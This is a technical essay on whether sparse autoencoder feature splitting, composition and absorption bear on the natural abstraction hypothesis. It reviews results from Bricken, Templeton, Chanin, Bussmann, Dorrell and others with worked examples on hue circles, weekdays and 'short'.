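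In some systems the choice of parts hardly matters. Whether we split 1,000 rolls of a die into the first and second half, odd and even rolls, or two random halves, the natural latent is the die's bias, to a good approximation. This is because the rolls are interchangeable, whereas animals in the same kennel have more in common with each other than with those in the other kennel. Whenever groups contain smaller groups, as species contain breeds, the natural latent depends on whether the division separates close relatives or keeps them together.

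Even with the die, the size of the parts has some effect. Wentworth and Lorell estimate that *n* coin flips determine the bias to within roughly 1/√*n*, which is about 0.03 for 1,000 flips. With 100,000 flips in each part, it would be about 0.003. Larger parts therefore give a more precise value, but of the same quantity.

Perhaps a learner could use the data to decide which variables to group together. In an online exchange about the theory, daniel c and another participant discuss searching a set of variables for subsets that have a nontrivial natural latent. He adds that the subsets may be able to overlap. Wentworth and Lorell similarly suggest that agents who want to communicate look for parts of the world over which natural latents exist, and use words for those latents.

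In the kennels, such a search would succeed too often, because all seven ways of sorting the four animals into two groups have a natural latent. The latent always includes *G*. It also includes *F*₁ if both groups contain an animal from kennel 1, and *F*₂ if both contain an animal from kennel 2.

| Division of the four animals | Number of ways | Natural latent | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennel against kennel | 1 | *G* | 1 bit |
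| One animal against the other three | 4 | *G* and the breed in that animal's kennel | 2 bits |
| Two mixed pairs | 2 | *G*, *F*₁ and *F*₂ | 3 bits |

None of the six ways to sort the four animals into three groups has a natural latent, so requiring more parts doesn't select one of the seven either. A learner could add a rule, such as preferring the latent with the most information or the one with the least, but these two rules select latents at opposite ends of the table. The search does at least rule out a continuum, because it produces only four distinct variables, counting (*G*, *F*₁) and (*G*, *F*₂) separately. This fits the many-level reading better than the single-level one.

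A more promising reply is that the world makes some divisions more natural than others. Wentworth and Lorell typically picture the parts as separated in space or time, such as chunks of gas in different places or the state of a system at two different times. Most observers could identify these parts, whatever their other concepts. The mixed pairs look contrived by comparison, because each is spread over both kennels. If learners generally divide their observations by place and time, they are much less likely to disagree about the parts.

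But separation in space does not determine whether we get "dog" or "short-haired dog", because two animals in the same kennel are in different places, just as the two kennels are. Separation in time even restores the 3-bit answer. If we compare all four animals today with the same four tomorrow, and nobody moves or replaces them, all three coins have the same values on both days.

Separation also comes in degrees. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. If after *T* steps one component of the state has almost certainly stayed the same, while the process has thoroughly scrambled the rest, they expect the unchanged component to be an approximate natural latent between the beginning and the end. Which component stays the same can depend on *T*. A dog asleep now will very probably be asleep in a second, but that tells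 you little about whether it will be asleep at noon next Tuesday. Its breed will be the same both times. A short interval therefore tends to give a finer latent than a long one.

If a system has some very fast processes, some very slow ones and none in between, a wide range of intervals will give the same latent, so observers who choose different intervals within that range can still arrive at the same concept. If the processes run at every speed, the unchanged component will shrink gradually as the interval grows, and there may be no clean natural latent. The theory can describe both situations, but it does not establish which is more common.

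The paper therefore gives the reply only limited support. Its examples show that separated parts often have natural latents, but its mathematics does not require the parts to be separated, and it does not prove that different learners will choose the same separation. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* calls the bias of a die a natural Schelling point, an option people would settle on without conferring, because it is the only variable with the required properties. That argument works when one set of 1,000 rolls is compared with another, but in the kennels Alice and Bob would first need a Schelling point for how to make the division.

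For language models it is even less clear what the parts should be. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* stresses that latents are particular to an environment, and that these models have mostly observed human-written text, not the physical world. In text, separation would presumably mean distance between passages. Two neighbouring sentences share a lot, including who "she" refers to. Two halves of an article share less, but still have the same language, subject and probably author. Two articles from the same newspaper may share only the language and a house style. Anyone using the theory to predict the level of a model's concepts would first have to show which of these comparisons the model's training favours.

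## Base64, colours and weekdays: features that split as dictionaries grow

The theory of natural latents does not settle how finely a language model should divide the world, so the evidence has to come from experiments. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues coined the term "feature splitting" after training dictionaries of several sizes on a one-layer transformer, a very small network of the kind behind modern language models.

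Their clearest case involves base64, a way of writing any computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. In the dictionary with 512 features, a single feature is active throughout such strings. The dictionary with 4,096 features has three, which together cover about the same ground:

- One prefers letters.
- One prefers digits. The model reads text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and two neighbouring digits would normally form a single token. After a token that is a lone digit, the next token is therefore unlikely to be a digit, and this feature lowers the model's predictions for digits accordingly.
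- One puzzled the researchers until they noticed that it responded strongly to a token that encodes six spaces. It prefers base64 strings that decode to ordinary text.

The dictionary with 16,384 features has many more base64 features.

A feature for the word "the" in mathematical prose splits in a similar way. In the smallest dictionary, it makes words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. Larger dictionaries have separate versions for machine learning, which make "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, and for abstract algebra and topology, which make "quotient" and "subgroup" more likely. The narrower features therefore differ in both the texts that activate them and their effects on the model's predictions.

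But when Bricken and colleagues linked features that were active on similar tokens, they found that features at one dictionary size could both split and merge to form the features at the next, so the features do not form a tree. We would expect this if some groupings cut across each other, like the rows and columns of the six clumps, or if some boundaries moved as the dictionary grew.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of "true features". These would often form tight clusters, and a small dictionary would summarise each cluster with one broad feature. On this view, larger dictionaries split features because they resolve the clusters more finely, and splitting should end once the dictionary has room for every true feature. They also raised the possibility that some features are continuous families that no finite list of directions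 uniquely describes. They suggested that this might explain why splitting continued, and acknowledged that there might then be no correct number of features to find.

### Narrower features and new ones

A larger dictionary can also have features for things that a smaller one missed altogether. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Leask and colleagues cite this paper for their example of chemical elements that have features only in a larger dictionary.

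A larger dictionary can gain a feature by filling a gap or by splitting an existing feature. If the small dictionary had nothing for tellurium, a tellurium feature in the larger one fills a gap without changing the level of any existing feature. Base64 strings already had a feature, which the larger dictionary split into finer ones, including one for digits. Telling the cases apart requires checking how the small dictionary represented the same texts. If it had a general chemistry feature that loosely covered tellurium, the new tellurium feature may count as either a split or an addition.

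The 2026 edition of *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports, as a main result, a systematic relationship between how frequent a concept is and how large a dictionary must be to have a feature for it. This makes sense because a feature for a rare concept reduces the error on only a few texts, so a small dictionary can lower its loss more by using the space for a common one. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but even in the largest dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them.

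The number of features is also not a good measure of how finely a dictionary divides things. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were "dead", meaning they were not active on any of 10 million sample tokens, compared with about 2% in the smallest. The largest dictionary had 32 times as many features as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many working ones.

### Hues on a circle

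Features can split for two different reasons. A "dog" feature might split into "terrier", "spaniel" and so on because dogs come in breeds. A "colour" feature might split into "red", "orange" and "yellow" even if the network represents a continuous range of shades, with nothing corresponding to the dictionary's boundaries.

Suppose that a network represents hue as a point on a circle of radius 1. A dictionary covers the circle with *N* evenly spaced directions and uses one of them at a time. Each direction then serves an arc of angle 2π/*N*, and the worst-placed hues are at the ends of the arc, at an angle of π/*N* from the nearest direction. The dictionary can adjust the strength of a direction but not its angle. The best reconstruction is the closest point along that direction, which leaves

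$$\text{worst relative error} = \sin(\pi/N)$$

With seven directions, the worst error is 43%. Reducing it to 10% takes 32 directions, and reducing it to 1% takes 315. No finite number of directions removes the error completely. Each doubling of *N* cuts the average squared error to about a quarter, so there is no natural place to stop, as on the smooth curve for *R*(*n*).

A dictionary with three directions 120 degrees apart could rebuild every hue exactly by mixing two of them at a time. But mixing increases the sparsity penalty. A hue halfway between two of these directions needs a strength of 1 from each, so the penalty applies to a total of 2. A direction pointing straight at that hue would need a strength of only 1, so training will tend to add it if the dictionary has room.

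Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, generalise both parts of this argument. Suppose that a feature occupies *d* dimensions, that its vectors have length *t*, and that the dictionary can use at most *k* directions at once, where *k* is less than *d*. They prove that keeping the error below ε requires at least

$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

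directions, where *C* does not depend on ε. For a circle with one direction at a time, *d* = 2 and *k* = 1, so the number grows in proportion to the accuracy, as it did between 32 and 315. For *d* = 3, ten times the accuracy takes about a hundred times as many directions. If *k* is at least *d*, then *d* directions are enough and nothing needs to split. (Their theorem counts whole lines, which extend both ways from the centre, so it would give 16 and 158 for the circle. Strengths in an ordinary dictionary are never negative, so each direction covers only one side.)

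They also prove that when a feature's vectors are spread evenly over all its directions, the usual sparsity penalty makes the compact solution, *d* perpendicular directions that span the feature, unstable. One can always lower the loss by turning a spare direction towards the region between them. They argue that this continues until every point is within an angle of roughly λ/*t* of some direction, where λ is the weight on the sparsity penalty. Splitting would then stop at a point that depends on λ, which the experimenter chooses. Halving λ would roughly double the number of directions around a circle in the same network.

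Dalili and Mahdavi therefore designed an autoencoder whose basic unit is a small group of directions rather than a single direction. They tested it on an artificial circle, sphere and helix in a space of 64 dimensions. Five standard designs, each with 256 features, spread every shape over tens or hundreds of features, while a single group in the new design covered a whole shape. The data were the same in both cases, so the splitting came from the design of the autoencoder. Because the shapes were artificial, the result leaves open how much splitting in real models has this cause.

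### Why a continuum is the harder case

Sub-kinds are consistent with the many-level reading. If dog breeds are clearly separate, two dictionaries that both divide dogs into breeds will divide them the same way. Splitting then shows only that the network has information at more than one level.

Nothing determines where to divide a circle of hues. Rotating all 32 directions by three degrees, or by a hundredth of a degree, leaves the errors around the circle exactly as large as before. Infinitely many dictionaries are therefore equally good, and their features can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. If those features were the network's concepts, they would violate claim 1b, which requires gaps between natural abstractions.

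A defender can reply that the natural abstraction is hue itself. Temperature also varies continuously, but it is still one abstraction. Claim 1b requires gaps between variables, not between the values of one variable. The 32 directions would then be 32 rough readings of hue, and 315 directions would give more precise readings without changing the level of the concept.

I think this reply works for hue as a whole, but it makes "orange" just a stretch of the circle. A defender who wants to count orange as a natural abstraction then needs some other reason to draw its boundaries in a particular place.

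### Telling sub-kinds from a continuum

One proposed test measures how often the narrower features are active together. Suppose a feature *X* in a small dictionary splits into *X*₁, *X*₂ and *X*₃ in a larger one. If the same activation vector often contains a mixture of the three, they probably span a continuous space, as red, green and blue do on a screen. If they are active together no more often than features chosen at random, they are probably separate kinds that the small dictionary combined. The result could also be intermediate, with *X*₁ a separate kind and *X*₂ and *X*₃ blending into each other.

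The circle calculation shows a weakness in this test. If a dictionary covers a continuum finely enough and the sparsity penalty is strong, it uses one direction at a time, so its features will rarely be active together even though there is no gap between them. It helps to check which features overlap, since those on a continuum should overlap mainly with their neighbours. A more direct check is to see whether the network's own activations occupy the space between two directions.

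Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature reducible if it breaks down into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that are never active together, as breeds of dog might. To find irreducible features, they grouped dictionary features that point in similar directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 Small, three of the groups produced circles, with the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century arranged in order. They found few other interpretable examples, and were unsure whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

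An irreducible feature need not be continuous. The days sat at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them. But when Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", the activations moved towards Sunday and Tuesday respectively, which suggested that the space between the days might represent times of day.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested that suggestion, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, and found that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states. Times of day moved the activations around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather moved them by similar amounts. The researchers then pushed the activation for a weekday halfway towards the next day and asked the model to predict an hour, as in "The train leaves on Wednesday at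 around". The prediction changed by less than 0.02 hours (about a minute). A push of the same size in a direction off the ring changed it by one to two hours.

They also looked for anything else that might fill the gaps between days. Sentences that were ambiguous between two days moved the activation towards the centre of the ring, not across to the other day. In ordinary web text, the activations for each day were widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from context that shifted all seven days together. Subtracting this shift left seven clusters.

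Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weekdays have seven discrete values, so they may be unusually likely to look discrete. They leave colour, which varies continuously, to future work. Dalili and Mahdavi mention colours as a circular feature only in passing, so the hue circle is still more an illustration than an established case of splitting along a continuum.

Seven directions can match seven fixed points exactly, but they leave a worst-case error of 43% on a continuous ring. If the weekdays are seven states, position on the ring gives a dictionary no reason to go beyond seven features as it grows. An early comparison of GPT-2 dictionaries partly fits this. The dictionary with 768 features had a single weekday feature, close to the average of the individual days. One with 49,152 features had features for individual days, but also some that covered several days.

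### From the hypothesis to a prediction about dictionaries

The argument from splitting needs a premise about how networks store concepts, as well as the two about levels and dictionaries. In full, the premises to add to the claim that networks learn natural abstractions are:

1. Natural abstractions all sit at one level.
2. The network stores each of them as one direction.
3. The dictionary recovers those directions, and does not divide them further when it has room to spare.

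Together, the four claims imply that features will stop splitting once a dictionary reaches the right size. If splitting continues, at least one of the claims is false, but the splitting alone does not show which one.

Wentworth's own examples contradict the premise that natural abstractions sit at a single level. Without that premise, the other claims lead to a weaker prediction. If a network stored "dog" and "terrier" as two directions, a growing dictionary should add "terrier" and keep "dog". It should stop gaining new features once it had found every level that the network uses, but nobody knows how large a dictionary that would take.

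The premise about directions is a version of what critics call the strong feature hypothesis. This hypothesis holds that a network's computation consists of directions, each with a meaning people can understand, so a long enough list of features would describe the network completely. Much evidence supports a weak version, in which networks represent many concepts as directions.

One objection is that it is unclear what counts as "one concept". A network might represent "dog" and "greyhound" as two separate features, or greyhounds as a variation on "dog", and it is hard to say which concept is simpler. The premise assumes that a correct list of simple concepts exists before anyone has looked at the network. The circular features are also a problem, because a ring needs a plane rather than a single direction.

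Another objection is that a network can contain knowledge that no direction represents. Many small mechanisms in a chess program might together keep its knight moves legal, without any part of the program representing the rule. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit. The missing London boroughs could be an example. A still larger dictionary should include the remaining 40% if every piece of knowledge has its own direction, but if some of the knowledge is tacit, those directions may not exist.

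The mathematics of natural abstractions does not supply this premise either. Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that Wentworth's theorems did not cover how a mind encodes its abstractions. The theorems concerned what information a summary contains, and a network can encode the same information in many ways. Wentworth agreed entirely, and replied that encoding had been his main work for the past month and would probably remain so in the near future. The later theorem about natural latents still leaves the encoding open, so a network could store a natural abstraction as a direction, as a ring or in some more scattered form without contradicting any of these results.

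The premise about the dictionary is doubtful even if the network's own features are cleanly organized. The network represents the hue circle as one simple feature, but the dictionary splits it into 32 or 315 pieces. The sparsity penalty can also lead a dictionary to merge independent properties or to learn general features that miss some of the cases they should cover, so its units may differ from the network's even when the features aren't continuous.

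### How much splitting counts as evidence

Splitting is weak evidence against the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis, because it is very likely whether the hypothesis is true or false. A dictionary with one direction for every activation vector in its training data could reconstruct each vector perfectly with a single active feature. No real dictionary is that large, but training rewards moving towards that extreme whenever doing so improves reconstruction or reduces the number of active features, whatever concepts the network has.

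Features would probably also split for reasons unrelated to the method used to find them. Text contains many broad topics with narrower ones inside them, and a model has to track both to predict text well. This is true whether different minds share a set of natural abstractions or each mind divides the world in its own way.

Feature splitting is weak evidence about the natural abstraction hypothesis on the many-level reading, as an example with made-up numbers illustrates. Suppose someone gives the hypothesis, read this way, a 50% chance of being true. She expects features to split with 95% probability if it is true and 99% if it is false. After seeing them split, she should lower her confidence from 50% to about 49%.

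Feature splitting is evidence against the single-level reading, but how strong that evidence is depends on the other premises. Suppose someone gives the reading a 50% chance of being true, and trusts dictionaries enough to give splitting a probability of only 60% if it is true and 99% otherwise. Seeing features split should lower their credence in the reading to about 38%. Someone who thinks dictionaries would split almost any network's features should hardly change their credence.

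How features split could be more informative than the fact that they do. Suppose researchers trained many dictionaries on one network's activations for colour words. If the boundaries between colour features fell in different places each time, and the activations were spread evenly across them, the colour categories would look like products of the dictionary. If the boundaries kept falling in the same gaps, as they should for the seven weekdays, the divisions would come from the network itself. To compare minds as well as dictionaries, researchers would have to repeat the experiment on networks with different training and check whether the gaps were in the same places.

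## Einstein and the blue square: features made by the sparsity penalty

As a dictionary grows, some features split into narrower ones. Others combine features that were separate in a smaller dictionary, as "blue square" combines "blue" and "square", which researchers call composition. In absorption, a feature keeps its general meaning but stops activating in some cases, like a feature for words starting with S that doesn't activate on "short". The sparsity penalty favors both composition and absorption, even when the network represents the separate or general concepts well.

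### Moving features between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues found signs of composition by moving features from one dictionary into another trained on the same network, a method they call stitching. They used their eight GPT-2 Small dictionaries, all trained on layer 8, and two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, one with 16,384 features and the other with 32,768.

Suppose we copy one feature from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the feature adds information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it a novel feature. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. They call such a feature a reconstruction feature.

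Testing every combination of features would take too long, so they sorted features by direction. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as novel if its similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 for GPT-2 or 0.4 for Gemma. They chose both thresholds after an exploratory analysis, so the exact number of novel features depends on their judgement.

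Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these responds to "make sure", and its nearest neighbours have a similarity of only about 0.3. The smallest dictionary's average error is 3.29 on text where this feature is active and 2.70 elsewhere. The larger dictionary's error rises about half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52. Adding all the unmatched features to the smallest dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%, which indicates that it was incomplete as well as coarse.

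The other 879 features overlapped with features already in the small dictionary. Leask and colleagues linked each one to its close neighbours in that dictionary, then swapped each linked group as a whole. The swaps almost always reduced the number of active features. Their effect on the error is less clear, because the paper reports in one place that it fell on average and in another that it generally rose.

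In some groups, one feature in the small dictionary was linked to several in the large one, as we would expect from splitting. In others, several features in the small dictionary were linked to a single feature in the large one, which suggested that the single feature combined them.

### Taking Einstein apart

If a feature combines several others, a sparse autoencoder might be able to find the parts. Leask and colleagues therefore trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 dictionary instead of on activations from text. The resulting meta-dictionary had 2,304 entries and used an average of about four to rebuild each direction.

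The meta-SAE split a feature that responds to Albert Einstein into science and scientists, famous people, astronomy, German names and words, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. An earlier post on the same work, Bart, Michael and Patrick's *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, gives the weights, which range from 0.31 for science to 0.19 for the capital E. The meta-SAE split a rugby feature into sports, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with R, and activities in general. The parts of a feature for the Android operating system included mobile phones and, less obviously, Californian cities.

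To check that such decompositions were informative, Leask and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe the features and the meta-dictionary's entries. They then gave it the descriptions of the entries active for one feature and asked it to pick that feature from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 randomly selected features, compared with 20% expected by chance. The descriptions clearly carry information, but the task may have been easier because the same model wrote and matched them.

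The meta-dictionary also explains only 55.47% of the variance in the directions. Bart and colleagues say the unexplained part of the Einstein direction may be something unique to him or may divide further. They studied one layer of one small model, and they do not claim to have found the true atoms of the network's computation.

A reader objected that one might be able to train a smaller, lossy meta-dictionary even on an ideal dictionary, as long as it could discard rare properties with little loss. One of the researchers replied that ideal features would have no structure relating them, so a meta-dictionary would find nothing. He was not sure that a dictionary of such features was possible or desirable.

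The entries also closely resemble the features of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. When the researchers replaced each entry's direction with its nearest match from the smaller GPT-2 dictionaries and retrained only the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. They expect a meta-dictionary as large as the original to relearn the original features. The experimenter therefore has to choose the size of the meta-dictionary too, and the size affects which parts appear.

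The researchers did find some evidence that the parts affect the model's output. Replacing GPT-2's Tokyo feature with its Paris feature changed the model's preferred answers about country, language, continent and currency all at once. By swapping individual entries of the meta-dictionary, they could make the model answer that Tokyo speaks French and uses the euro but is still in Japan and Asia. But they managed only four of the fifteen possible combinations of changes. One successful edit made the model place Tokyo in France by adding an entry for words ending in "-us", and they found their own explanation of this unsatisfying.

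### Why nine features cost less than six

A dictionary of six features can represent the nine coloured shapes, but each shape then requires two active features instead of the one it would require if every combination had its own feature.

Suppose that the network represents a blue square as the sum of a "blue" direction and a "square" direction, each of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Both dictionaries can rebuild this vector exactly. A penalty on the number of active features charges the first dictionary 2 and the second 1. If the penalty is on the sum of the strengths, the first still pays 2, because each feature has a strength of 1. The second pays the length of the combined vector,

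$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$$

So composition lowers the loss under either penalty, even if colour and shape vary independently, but it requires a larger dictionary. Ten colours and ten shapes take 20 features when separate and 100 when combined, so only a large dictionary has room for many combinations.

Composition also explains why the features of different dictionaries need not form a tree. When "dog" splits into breeds, each breed has one parent, but "blue square" has two, "blue" and "square", and neither of them contains the other. Each combination is narrower than both its parents, so a dictionary of nine combinations looks finer than one of six properties. But the six properties can already make every distinction that the nine combinations make, so the apparent change of level adds no information about the shapes.

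If you know that something is blue and square, you already know that it is a blue square. But if you know only that someone is a famous German scientist whose name starts with E, learning that he is Einstein lets you predict much more, such as mentions of relativity. "Einstein" could therefore be a natural abstraction even though part of its direction breaks down into other concepts. The meta-dictionary does not distinguish these cases because it represents only how directions combine. Bart and colleagues suggest that "Einstein" may be a more appropriate abstraction than its parts in some contexts.

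The same post shows how composition and splitting can occur together. In the GPT-2 dictionary with 24,576 features, one feature responds to the word "talk", and a meta-dictionary represents it with a single entry for talking. In the next larger dictionary, this feature splits into seven. Most of those the post lists combine the talking entry with entries for further properties, such as verbs used as nouns or phrases like "let's". The researchers caution that they trained this meta-dictionary on all eight dictionaries together. Broad directions recur across the sizes, which probably helped "talk" get its own entry.

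### The feature for S that missed "short"

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied absorption using a task with clear right answers, naming the first letter of a word. They mainly used Gemma 2 2B and previously published dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features. For comparison, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples which direction in the activations indicates each letter.

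No dictionary had single features that matched the probe. In layer 3, for example, one feature looks like a detector for words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines how often the feature is right when active with the share of S-words it catches, is 0.81 out of 1. But it does not activate on "short", although the model can spell the word and the probe classifies it correctly.

A different feature, which responds to variants of "short", activates instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it activates about five times as strongly on this word as the main feature usually does, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction.

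When the researchers switched this feature off, the model became much less confident that "short" starts with S. After they removed the S component from the feature's direction, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect. So the model does use the general information "starts with S" when it processes "short", but the dictionary has moved that information into the feature for "short".

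Suppose a parent concept is present on 10% of tokens, and a child concept on 2%, always together with the parent. A faithful dictionary activates the parent's feature on the full 10% and the child's on 2%, an average of 0.12 active features per token. Under absorption, the child's feature represents both concepts, and the parent's feature is active only on the other 8%, so the average is 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, so the sparsity penalty favors absorption.

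Chanin and colleagues prove a more general version, in which absorption can also be partial. If *p*₁₁ is the share of tokens with both concepts, *p*₁₀ is the share with the parent alone, and δ is the degree of absorption from 0 to 1, the sparsity cost is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

This falls steadily as δ rises, so training favours full absorption whenever the child occurs at all. Their proof lets the child's direction grow longer as it takes in the parent's. If every direction must have length 1, the child's feature needs a strength of 1.41 instead, and the penalty in the example is about 0.108, which is still less than 0.12.

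Giving a dictionary the right number of entries does not prevent absorption. Chanin and colleagues also trained a dictionary with four entries on artificial data with four known features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature (the child) could occur only together with another (the parent), the dictionary absorbed the parent into the child and left the two unrelated features intact.

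They found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. They think their measure underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the general feature is completely off and a single other feature clearly takes its place. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, by which point the model has already moved the information about the letter to later words.

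Absorption makes it hard to assign a level to a dictionary, because "words starting with S, except 'short'" is neither the general concept nor one of its natural subdivisions. The experiment on "short" shows that the network does have a general concept of words starting with S, though someone who looked only at the dictionary might conclude that it doesn't.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training loss to make absorption less attractive. A Matryoshka dictionary, named after the Russian nesting dolls, puts its features in a fixed order and has to rebuild each activation several times, using more of them each time. Apart from a term that revives unused features, its loss is

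$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\|_2^2$$

where **x̂**_*m* is the reconstruction from the first *m* features only. For Gemma 2 2B, they set the sizes in the list 𝓜 to 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

Suppose the feature for S is among the first 2,048 and the feature for "short" comes later. The smallest reconstruction cannot use the "short" feature, so it would lack the S direction if the S feature were inactive on that word. Training therefore favors keeping the general feature active on all its cases.

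With an average of 40 active features, the Matryoshka dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard design. It needed an average of one feature per first letter, rather than the three needed by the standard dictionary. But the Matryoshka dictionary explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70% against 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

Bussmann and colleagues also trained dictionaries on a small language model trained on children's stories. An ordinary dictionary with 300 features had a feature for female words, such as "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an ordinary dictionary with 1,000 features, the matching feature no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 features had a general feature that still responded to "Lily", as well as features for individual names.

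The many-level reading predicts a dictionary with both broad and narrow features. But this training method requires good summaries at several sizes, which the experimenter chooses, so it would push a dictionary towards broad and narrow features even if the network favoured a single level. On artificial data with a known hierarchy, the Matryoshka dictionary recovered the hierarchy and the ordinary one did not. This shows that the method can find an existing hierarchy, but researchers would need to try it on data without a hierarchy to check that it does not impose one.

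The repair is also incomplete. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) evaluated current designs on visual data. The features usually provided a basis for sensible hierarchies, but absorption, both all-or-nothing and gradual, still damaged them systematically.

Using a small dictionary doesn't avoid the problem, because it introduces a different distortion. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that a dictionary with fewer entries than there are underlying features merges parts of correlated features. They trace this merging to the reconstruction error, not the sparsity penalty, and it gets worse as the dictionary gets smaller. A broad feature in a small dictionary may therefore be a mixture that the network does not represent as one concept.

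### What an optimal dictionary can contain

These results raise the more general question of which sets of features could survive if training worked perfectly. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) answers part of this question for the standard loss, which penalizes the sum of the feature strengths, without assuming what the network's true features are.

One of the results limits how two features can be related. Consider only the inputs on which the first feature is off. Let *z* be the strength of the second feature on these inputs, *z̄* its average over all inputs, and θ the angle between the two directions. If the second feature is sometimes off, a stable pair must satisfy

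$$\min\left(\frac{z}{\bar{z}} - 1\right) \le -\cos\theta \le \max\left(\frac{z}{\bar{z}} - 1\right)$$

If the first feature is "dog" and the second is "labrador", then "labrador" is off whenever "dog" is off, so *z* is always 0 and both ends of the range are −1. The cosine must then be 1, so the two directions coincide and there is only one feature. A fully optimised dictionary therefore cannot contain both "dog" and "labrador" in their ordinary senses.

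This restriction does not apply to unrelated features. If the second feature is independent of the first and is active on 2% of inputs, always with the same strength, the range is −1 to 49 and any angle is allowed.

Splitting and absorption both remove the conflict between "dog" and "labrador". Splitting replaces "dog" with one feature per breed, while absorption reduces it to "dog other than labrador". Both make the features mutually exclusive, and Dorrell shows that the loss favours mutually exclusive features.

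Real dictionaries seem to follow this rule. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of features in a GPT-2 Small dictionary and found no violations on the kind of text used to train it. Violations appeared when the dictionary processed French or German Wikipedia, or code, and most of them involved hierarchies. For instance, a feature that responds to French loan words in English was active on so much of the French text that it was active everywhere a narrower grammatical feature was. Whether two features form a parent and child can therefore depend on the text as well as the network.

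Dorrell also derives a test for whether an extra feature would lower the loss. When the penalty is 2λ times the sum of the strengths, adding a feature lowers the loss if the dictionary's error on some input is longer than λ.

This test explains why a dictionary for the coloured shapes would grow from six features to nine and then stop. The penalty makes each active strength too small by λ. With six features, the error on a blue square is λ in the "blue" direction and λ in the "square" direction, for a total length of about 1.41λ. This is over the limit of λ, so adding a feature for blue squares lowers the loss. With nine features, the error is exactly λ, so a tenth feature would not lower the loss.

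More generally, splitting can stop once there is a feature for every direction from the dictionary's constant term in which some data point lies more than λ away. If the data are varied enough, this could take almost one feature per data point.

Dorrell concludes that feature splitting is probably not evidence that networks lack hierarchies, since this kind of dictionary necessarily splits them. However, the theory gives necessary but not sufficient conditions, idealises the encoder, and was tested only on pairs and small sets of features.

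The weight on the penalty can also decide between a coarse and a fine description. Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider a family of concepts, such as apple, banana and pear under "fruit", with *k* members present at once. The dictionary pays λ for each active feature. It can use one feature for each member or a single feature for the whole family, and the single feature is cheaper when λ is above

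$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

Here α measures how much of each member the shared direction fails to capture. We can recover the formula by comparing costs. Separate features cost *k*λ and leave no error, while the shared feature costs λ and leaves an error of *k*α². (Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" for the case where the parent replaces its children, which is almost the reverse of its usual meaning.)

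With three members present and α = 0.5, the boundary is at λ = 0.375. At λ = 0.3, separate features give a loss of 0.9 and the shared one gives 1.05, so the dictionary represents each fruit separately. At λ = 0.4, the losses are 1.2 and 1.15, so it represents them only as fruit. The network and the data are the same in both cases. When only one member is present at a time, the separate feature has the lower loss whatever λ is.

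### How far to trust the levels

How general a dictionary's features are therefore depends partly on its size, its loss and the weight on its sparsity penalty. This undermines the argument from splitting, which depends on dictionaries recovering the network's own directions. If a dictionary has a feature for every breed but none for "dog", that is only weak evidence that the network lacks a general concept of dogs, because the loss would favour this result even if the network had one.

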